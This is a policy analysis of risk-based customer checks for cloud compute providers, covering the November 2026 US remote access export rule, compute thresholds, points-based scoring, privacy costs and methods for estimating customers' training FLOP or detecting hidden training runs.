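An investor who splits a project among three companies can keep each company's compute use low. The investor will find it harder to hide that all three registered in the same month, won't name their owners and pay from the same bank account. Supporters of a risk-based approach want cloud providers to consider such details along with the amount of compute.

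The approach comes from banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, made it the first of its 2012 recommendations. A bank judges a customer's risk from who the customer is, which countries it deals with, and which services it uses. A needlessly complicated ownership structure or a link to a sanctioned country raises the risk. A stock exchange listing lowers it, because a listed company already has to disclose its main owners. The bank then chooses simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence.

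FATF gives no formula for combining these facts, but a few of them require stricter checks whatever the bank's own judgement. For example, banks must apply enhanced due diligence to a foreign head of state, however small the account. Amounts also matter, partly in relation to the customer, and banks have to examine unusually large transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose. By the same reasoning, an order for 1,000 H100s would be ordinary from a well-funded AI company but strange from a firm that registered last month and has no staff.

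Banks show that companies can run such a system, but it may not work for compute. Banks have learned from decades of prosecutions which signs tend to accompany money laundering. Compute providers know of very few cases of the misuse they would be looking for, so at first they would mostly be guessing how much weight to give each sign.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The compute rule in force that comes closest to this approach is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export control that took effect on 19 November 2026. It combines the amount of compute with where the customer or its parent is based, and makes an exception for one kind of workload.

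Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in certain countries. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this includes their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent advanced chips through the cloud, even though selling it the same chips required a licence.

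The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on the January 2025 rules, lists 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, Lebanon, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Here, "covered customers" means companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places.

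A company now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to covered customers. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as being in embargoed countries. Exporting chips to a data centre in Norway could therefore require a licence because of a customer in Shanghai.

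If a data centre starts supplying covered customers above the limit after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by buying chips before signing a Chinese customer.

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed places. This goes further than the licence test. If a Shanghai fund owns 30% of a Singapore company, the company's ultimate parent is probably not in China, so its compute may not count towards the limit. The supplier should still find out about the fund, because a 30% shareholder may control the company in practice.

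Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These choose which products an online shop shows a customer, or which posts appear in a social media feed, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption makes workload part of the test, but a supplier relying on it needs a way to tell recommender systems from other workloads.

Data centres that already served covered customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Comments close on 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster, which leaves BIS 29 days to make any changes before the licence deadline.

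A separate part of the rule depends on location alone. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The 12-million-TPP allowance does not apply to these exports. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

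This is an export licence rule, not a general KYC scheme. It does not require cloud companies to identify all their customers or to look more closely at those who use the most compute. The rule would not affect an American start-up that rented 50,000 H100s. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis post by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), points out that even Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule shows how a government has combined these signals for the single purpose of limiting what companies from particular countries can do with US chips.

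### How BIS counts to 12 million

Suppose a data centre in Norway has three unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s. Each has 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. The chip supplier needs a licence only if BIS adds the three together.

BIS's explanation of the rule supports either reading, since its summary refers to supplying "companies" and its background section refers to "an entity". Law firms also differ. Morrison Foerster describe compute provided "to or for companies", while Wiley's lawyers describe compute provided "to an entity". Morrison Foerster add that the limit applies at a single data centre or across linked ones, and they identify the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for industry comments. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will count all its covered customers together.

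If the limit applies to each customer separately, it resembles the tier boundaries in other proposals, and a small customer can ignore it. If BIS adds customers' compute together, a Chinese start-up renting 50 H100s could push a data centre over the limit, which would give the operator a reason to turn the start-up away.

BIS justifies the limit only by saying that this much computing power can train or run advanced AI models. It does not explain why it chose 12 million TPP rather than 6 million or 50 million. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take a year to perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in California's SB 1047. Heim and Egan's example of a frontier training run needed 48,000 H100s. The limit therefore looks very low as a boundary for frontier training. It makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit how many users Chinese companies can serve with models they have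 already trained.

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. About 214 of Nvidia's B300s are enough, because their TPP reflects their 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, those 214 chips are only about as fast as 490 H100s, so a customer training at 8 bits on B300s would reach the limit with roughly a third less useful capacity than one using H100s.

### Reactions and early effects

BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips. The agency said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule come from outside BIS. Morrison Foerster objects to some of BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers, calling them "contestable". China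 has threatened countermeasures.

Some suppliers have gone much further than BIS requires. Companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs to any neocloud that rented any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources and summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had allowed customers to rent up to half their GPUs to Chinese firms. For neoclouds that buy from these sellers, the boundary of about 760 H100s has in effect dropped to zero.

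Some banks have similarly closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses, because assessing each one cost more than the account earned. FATF calls this "de-risking" and regards it as contrary to the risk-based approach, under which banks should manage risk customer by customer. A chip seller has the same incentive, because it loses only a little revenue by refusing a small Chinese customer but might lose its access to US chips by misjudging a large one.

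Thousands of B300s, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also write that banks have paused loans for related projects.

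The largest figure in circulation is $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), attributes it to the post by Nanos and colleagues, so it is SemiAnalysis's own count rather than an official statistic. It includes delayed contracts, which may still go ahead once the operator has a licence. The same post gives a separate figure of at least $11 billion, from public trade statistics on servers.

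None of these effects can be credited to the volume threshold alone. The halted shipments to Southeast Asia probably stem more from the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which applies even to small orders. The rule had been in force for just over two weeks when SemiAnalysis published its post, and suppliers may become less cautious once BIS has granted some licences and explained how it aggregates customers.

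### All signals, any signal, or points

A provider that looks at several signals has to decide how to combine them. It could check a customer closely only when every signal is present, or whenever any one is. It could also give points for each signal and closely check customers whose total is high enough.

A provider could combine three signals. The first is that the customer has more than 12 million TPP. The second is that its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, or that the provider can't establish who owns it. The third is that it is training AI models. Four hypothetical customers show how much the choice of method matters. The start-up, the newly formed firm and the university all train models, while the retailer only runs a recommender system.

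In the points column, a customer gets two points for more than 12 million TPP, or one for 4 to 12 million. It also gets two points for ownership or location, and one for training. Closer checks start at four points.

| Customer | TPP | Large volume? | Ownership or location? | Training? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US start-up, 2,000 H100s | 31.6 million | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| New foreign firm, owner unknown, 400 H100s | 6.3 million | no | yes | yes | 4 |
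| Chinese-owned retailer, 1,500 H100s | 23.7 million | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| University, 50 H100s | 0.8 million | no | no | yes | 1 |

If the provider checks only customers who show all three signals, it checks nobody. If it checks customers who show any one signal, it checks all four, including the university. If it assigns points to each signal and checks customers whose total passes a threshold, it checks the new firm and the retailer.

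BIS requires all its signals to be present together. On these facts, the start-up and the university fall outside the licence test because they aren't covered customers, and the retailer is exempt because it only makes recommendations. The new firm has too little compute to cross the limit by itself. But if its parent turned out to be Chinese, and BIS adds customers' compute together, the firm's 6.3 million TPP would use more than half of the data centre's allowance.

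The new firm is the customer that most needs a closer look. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 400 H100s cost about $9.6 million a year, which is a lot for a company that won't disclose who owns it. A volume threshold of 12 million TPP would miss this firm, and so would a test that requires all three signals.

The points system flags it, but the weights here are invented, and small changes to the scoring can change which customers get closer checks. If training were worth two points, the start-up would reach four and get them too. If the provider subtracted a point for a confirmed recommender system, the retailer would drop to three and no longer get them. A real provider would have to choose its weights without knowing in advance which customers deserved attention.

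### False alarms

The difference between the methods grows with the number of customers. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, of whom 2% use a large volume of compute, 5% have a worrying or unknown owner, and 20% train models. If the three signals are independent, only 2 customers have all of them, while about 2,550 have at least one. In practice, heavy users are more likely to be training models, so more than 2 customers would probably have all three, but the gap would still be very large.

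Whether it is worse for a provider to flag a harmless customer or miss a risky one depends on what happens to the customers it flags. A licence can take months and may never be granted, so it makes sense for BIS to require several signals together before a customer has to get one. Emailing a customer to ask who owns it takes little effort, so a single signal may be enough to justify it.

However, requiring every signal to be present before a check applies makes avoidance easier. A customer can escape the BIS licence test by defeating just one part of it, whether by hiding its parent company, staying below 12 million TPP or passing off its training as work on a recommendation system. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, and a Singapore address does little to reveal such an arrangement. If any one signal were enough to trigger a check, a customer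 would have to hide all of them.

Missing information can also undermine a test that requires every signal. If an unknown owner counts as harmless, a provider that wants the business is better off not asking. US export regulations limit this incentive by using the same broad definition of "knowledge" as the 2024 proposal. The table addresses the problem by counting an unknown owner as a signal.

A provider may struggle to identify a customer's owner even if it tries. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) discusses a different BIS rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The law firm warns that no commercial screening tool can add up stakes held by owners on different lists, and that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies to collect some of the ownership data they need. The law might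 prevent a European customer from answering questions about its owners, and a points system would give it the same score as one that is deliberately hiding them.

### Nationality as a signal

The BIS test depends on where a company and its parent are based, not on citizenship. A Toronto company run by a Chinese citizen is not a covered customer if it has no parent company elsewhere. A company based in Lebanon or Haiti is covered on the same terms as one based in China, even if it has no connection with anyone the US government is concerned about.

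Whether this is fair depends partly on the purpose of the check. BIS wants to limit the computing power available to companies from these countries, so a company's headquarters is directly relevant. For a provider trying to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, headquarters would be a poor indicator of risk, because almost no companies in any country plan such things and attackers can register a company wherever they like.

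The points system has a related flaw. It gives the Chinese-owned retailer and the firm with an unknown owner two points each, but only the firm can clear its points, by naming its owner. A fairer system would give most of the weight to facts that a customer can explain or correct, and would use country alone only where a law requires it. The reported behaviour of the chip sellers suggests that a Chinese-owned company may be unable to rent a chip from some neoclouds even if it is well below the limit and has complied with the rule.

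### Secret scores

A single published threshold is easy to understand. A customer can work out whether it is above 12 million TPP, plan for the checks and object if the provider has miscounted. With a points system, the customer may learn only that its order is under review. If the provider raises the weight on training and the start-up in the table then gets closer checks, the start-up cannot tell that its own conduct did not cause them.

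Publishing the weights would help honest customers, but it would also help the people the system is meant to find. If the owner of the new firm in the table read that checks start at four points, they could cut the order from 400 H100s to 250, which is just under 4 million TPP and would lower the score to three. Banks face the same problem and generally keep their scoring methods private. Under FATF's recommendations, they also may not tell customers that the bank has reported them to the authorities.

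A provider could publish the list of signals, keep the weights private, and give any customer it refuses a reason and a chance to correct the facts. Staff would have to review the high scores, which costs money, but the number of cases should be manageable if few customers score that high. This review would catch obvious mistakes but would be less effective at revealing a badly chosen weight, because reviewers would not see the customers the system had wrongly let through. To find those, the provider would also have to check some low-scoring customers at random.

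## The case against compute volume as a trigger

Even in a points system, a customer can face closer checks partly because they rent a lot of chips. Some critics would leave compute volume out. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments were then adopting would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, alongside other measures of risk. The essay addressed thresholds for models, and some of its objections are weaker against thresholds for customers.

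### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For more recent systems, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain at threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put it at about sixfold.

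Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

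At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a thirty-sixth as much in two years, about 2.8 × 10^24. A customer could then reach it while staying far below a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the effect of different rates, assuming H100s run at 40% utilisation and cost $2.74 an hour.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | H100-hours | Rental cost |
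|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10^26 | 70 million | $190 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 million | $21 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $5.3 million |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 28,000 | $77,000 |

The first and last rows show the two ends of the range given by Ho and colleagues. Most of the spread comes from k. The two older Llama generations imply gains of four- to fivefold a year. Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold a year, but Ho and colleagues trust that figure less.

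They also assume that efficiency improves equally for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one method saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, customers with modest budgets gain less than the sixfold figure suggests. However, Ho and colleagues left out "distilled" models, which learn from another model's output. A customer who copies an existing model this way might need less compute than the trend implies.

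Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse for any threshold set in dollars. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year, or about 900-fold in five years, which is close to the thousandfold fall projected by CNAS, a US think tank.

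### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

A boundary may also be too high from the start. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and SB 53. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most companies'.

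The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. Outsiders can't check that guess without figures for individual models.

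The disclosure is also less damaging to customer checks than to rules about models. A cumulative measure counts a customer's total use, which Egan and Heim put at two to four times the training run. On that estimate, a developer whose largest run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP would use between 1 and 2 × 10^26 altogether, and would cross a 10^26 boundary if the aggregation window were long enough. The customer most likely to stay below the boundary would be one that trains a single model, wastes little compute on failed runs and doesn't offer the result to the public, and a covert project might closely fit that description.

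McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as the size of its training run. Developers can measure capabilities, at least roughly. Kaplan discusses using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training but leaves out whatever the model learns in the second. A compute provider can see how many chips a customer has ordered, but it normally can't see the model's loss or capabilities, and neither exists before training begins. So the case for measuring capability instead of compute is much stronger for rules on developers than for checks by cloud companies.

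### How far a boundary can fall

Egan and Heim propose revising the threshold as efficiency rises. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, a regulator would have to halve the threshold about every four and a half months. With only yearly revisions, it would be six times too high just before each one. A rule could lower the threshold automatically, but the right rate might be anywhere in Ho and colleagues' range. Regular confidential reports from developers on how much compute their recent models took would be a better guide.

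Lowering the boundary to keep up with efficiency gains would stop working well after a few years, even for a regulator with good data. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 7.7 × 10^22 in four years. That is 54,000 H100-hours, or roughly $150,000 of compute, which a university lab or an ordinary software company might well buy. A boundary that low would no longer spare most smaller customers the closer checks. Efficiency gains are therefore at first an argument only against a fixed boundary, but eventually against any volume trigger that keeps tracking the same capability.

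Supporters of a compute trigger can reply that the threshold doesn't have to fall as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The first developer whose model can find unknown flaws in common software could exploit them before anyone else knows they exist. By the time hundreds of companies can train such a model, defenders have had a chance to find and repair many of the same flaws. On this view, the threshold should stay near the size of the largest current training runs, even if customers can then train models with older capabilities without being checked.

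People who want an older capability may not need to train a model, because they can often download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. A later AISI analysis put the lag at 4 to 7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Checking who rents enough chips to train such a model would achieve little once anyone can download one. But AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match more recent frontier jumps. A shorter lag also gives defenders less time.

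This reply is fairly convincing for software flaws, which companies can patch. It is weak for help with biological weapons, because defences such as new vaccines may take years to develop and distribute, and a model could remain dangerous long after the frontier has moved on. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons therefore has good reason to doubt that a boundary near the frontier is enough.

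A fixed threshold also catches too much, because as budgets grow, more developers cross it with models that are no longer among the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A provider could end up checking more and more ordinary developers while missing efficient ones. A threshold defined relative to the largest recent training runs would avoid much of this, provided the regulator knew how large those runs were.

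### Harm from small amounts of compute

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168 in AISI's November 2026 tests, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That would rent one H100 for about 61 hours. Nobody has proposed closer checks on customers who spend so little, and a provider that tried would have to check nearly all its customers.

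However, that $168 is the price of using a model, not of renting chips. Someone who uses GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI needs an account with OpenAI but not with a compute provider. The provider sees only OpenAI's total use. Neither a volume threshold nor identity checks at the provider would reveal who the user was, so OpenAI would have to look for misuse itself. If an attacker instead ran a downloaded model on rented chips, the provider could check the attacker, but it would see only a very small order.

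This objection applies to any volume trigger, whatever its threshold. A provider could still act on other signals, such as a forged identity document or an account linked to earlier attacks, but then the amount of compute does not help find the attacker. Supporters can fairly say that their checks are meant for the next developer to train a model with abilities like these. They would then need to admit that a volume trigger does almost nothing about people who misuse existing models, and argue for other safeguards against them.

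### Legitimate heavy users and privately owned chips

Most companies that rent thousands of chips presumably have an ordinary reason for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. This suggests that a provider looking only at volume would find many customers who aren't training frontier models, though their use isn't necessarily harmless.

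Suppose 300 customers cross a compute threshold and three of them are hiding something that matters. If the provider investigates all 300, it finds nothing in 99% of cases. Now suppose it investigates only those who also have an unexplained owner or a workload that doesn't match their stated business. If all three show such a sign, and so do a tenth of the others, the provider investigates about 33 customers and finds a problem with one in eleven. Real signals would miss some of the three, but the example still shows why the rarity of bad customers is a much weaker objection to using volume with other signals than to using volume alone.

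Cloud customer checks wouldn't cover developers who train on their own chips, whether the trigger was compute volume, identity, ownership or a combination of signals. To reach them, governments would have to impose duties on the developers themselves, as California does, or on chip sellers. Epoch AI expects the top developers may take a much larger share of world compute within a few years. If they house much of it in their own data centres, checks by cloud companies will cover a smaller part of frontier training.

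### Customers who move elsewhere

A customer who doesn't want to answer questions can look for a provider the rule doesn't cover. Nobody has measured how many would, because no general scheme has been in operation. The remote access rule has led some suppliers to refuse Chinese customers, but that is different from customers leaving to avoid checks.

Small customers can move abroad most easily. A person who needs one server can probably rent it in another country within minutes. A customer training a large model needs thousands of linked chips, and chips were scarce in early 2026. The United States can also regulate some foreign data centres through the chips they buy, as it does with the remote access rule. Customers moving abroad is therefore a more serious problem for signup checks and low boundaries than for a boundary near the frontier.

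A few large customers could still leave. A government-backed project might pay a foreign company to build a cluster with non-American chips. Honest companies might leave too if checks were slow or expensive. When a customer leaves, the government loses information it might have had under a milder rule. Lowering the threshold each year to offset rising efficiency would give more customers a reason to leave. Agreements between countries with large cloud industries would reduce both problems, but wouldn't bind countries that stayed out.

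All this applies to any national rule that customers find burdensome, whether it depends on volume, identity or ownership. It is more an argument for quick, internationally coordinated checks than against counting compute.

### Trade secrets and privacy

AI developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage, as IT之家 reports. A provider's records can reveal more than a single published figure. A rival could use the number of chips, the dates and the hours to estimate when a developer started a large run and how big it might be. Some of the largest cloud companies also train models that compete with their customers' models.

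Providers already hold much of this information because they need it for billing. The risk grows when they add descriptions of projects and personal details of owners, pass the records to a government, or keep them for years. Both the 2024 Commerce Department proposal and SB 1047 would have required providers to keep logs of customers' IP addresses for years, which might show where individual researchers were working and when.

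A provider needs far less information than that to apply a volume boundary. To measure cumulative use, it could keep one total per customer per month and delete the detailed logs when the aggregation window ends. For a capacity boundary, the number and type of chips in the contract may be enough. A report to the government could state only that a customer had crossed the boundary, unless the checks revealed a specific concern.

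Deletion could make later investigations harder. If investigators discovered that two customers had the same owner, they could add the customers' monthly totals together, but they might not be able to tell whether the two had been working on one model. Deletion also would not protect records that a government demands while the provider still has them. Protecting those records would require legal limits on who can request them and how they can be used.

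A high compute threshold protects most customers' privacy better than identifying every customer would, because providers collect detailed information from only a few. But those few also have the most valuable trade secrets, so a high threshold does little to reassure them.

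## Whether providers can measure what a customer uses

A provider can fairly easily total each customer's accelerator-hours for the month, because it already bills in them. Totaling FLOP is harder, because the provider doesn't know how fast the chips were working. Determining whether the customer was training a model is harder still, because the provider normally can't look at the customer's code or data.

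### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues drew on cloud companies' privacy policies and on interviews with providers to work out which technical records they keep.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | type of machine, hours of use | yes, to charge customers | hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | power draw, traffic between machines | yes, to keep the service running | yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
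| Single machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | some do | yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | code, data, training settings | no | – |

This evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, when no major provider had published its exact procedures for measuring use and billing for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar list and treats billing records as the most readily available way to monitor compute.

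The provider knows which chips each type of machine contains, so it can calculate a customer's capacity from the same records. A customer who rents 100 machines with eight H100s each has about 12.7 million TPP, just over the limit in the remote access rule.

The provider also knows how it has wired the machines together. If those 800 chips share a fast network, they can train one model efficiently, which would be much harder if they were scattered over ten regions. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a customer serving a model to the public exchanges data with its users constantly.

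### Why FLOP has to be estimated

To convert hours into FLOP, the provider needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. Nvidia publishes the peak speed, but utilisation depends largely on the customer's software. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak. The table shows how many FLOP one million H100-hours could amount to.

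| Utilisation | FLOP with 16-bit numbers | FLOP with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Differences in utilisation alone can change the amount of compute threefold. The number format can change it by another factor of two, and the bill doesn't show which format the customer used. The same million hours could therefore amount to between 0.7 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

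A mixture of chips is less of a problem, because the provider can allow for the difference in speed by keeping a separate total for each chip type. Suppose 750,000 of the hours were on H100s and 250,000 on older A100s, which peak at about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider would still have to guess whether both types had the same utilisation. If they were working on one training run, the H100s may have spent much of their time waiting for the A100s.

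Readings from the machines could narrow the range. Accelerators contain performance counters, which record measures such as the number of instructions executed. But the commonly reported "GPU utilisation" figure is only the share of time the chip was active, so a chip at 100% may be running far below its peak speed. Erben and colleagues add that there is no way to measure each program's utilisation when two share a chip. Power draw is a rougher guide, because it rises with the amount of work but not in proportion.

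### The European Commission's counting methods

Developers face a similar problem under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the compute used in training. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

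The hardware method converts chip-hours to FLOP in the same way a cloud company would. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100-hours, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP assuming 50% utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

The architecture method starts from the model instead. For many language models, the formula is:

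FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation counts just those parameters.

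The simple formula works well when the numbers of parameters and tokens are known. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare its result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They report that the hardware and architecture methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two. But a cloud company normally knows neither number, and developers often keep both secret, so it can only use the hardware method.

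Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A cloud company that knew everything except utilisation, and assumed it was 40%, would miss that standard whenever true utilisation was below 28% or above 52%. The standard applies to developers, who can measure their own utilisation, so the cloud company would not be breaking any rule.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore double the FLOP it gets from the same accelerator-hours. TPP mostly avoids this by multiplying speed by bit length. Equal counting makes sense for judging a model because, as Erben and colleagues find, halving the number of bits makes little difference to the model's quality if the number of operations stays the same. But it means a cloud company also has to find out from the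 customer which number format it uses.

The Commission also has to decide which work counts as training. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Evaluations of the model and failed experiments whose results the developer throws away don't count. On a cloud bill, all of this work appears as hours on the same chips.

### Telling training from other work

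If a provider could tell when a customer was training, it could leave out the hours spent serving users and estimate the size of the training run more accurately. Training has a recognisable pattern in which the chips calculate at high power, slow down while they exchange results, and start again, often about once a second. Serving a model is less regular because requests arrive at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements in which training came within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power, while inference, the running of a finished model, came within about 21%.

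Researchers have used such differences to build classifiers, programs that sort workloads by type. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers more than 3,000 accelerator workloads, distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly built datasets of this kind by running the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' workloads would probably be harder to classify. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports the results to a regulator.

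Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when customers try to hide it. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, reading nine built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time.

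The classifier judges about 30 seconds at a time, or about 2,880 periods a day. At that error rate, a single chip doing no training could set off nearly 90 false alarms a day. The provider would have to wait for a consistent pattern over hours or days instead of reacting to every alarm, which is reasonable when looking for a training run that lasts for months.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried 20 families of disguise, including mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested each family on a classifier trained on the others. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. It did worst on single GPUs when the disguises were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting only 43% to 87%. These results are encouraging for large training runs, which need many chips, but the tests used machines with at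 most eight GPUs rather than thousands.

The built-in readings also have to be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls the machine's software could invent readings or replay those from a harmless job. Instead of relying on built-in readings, they clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, based on 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

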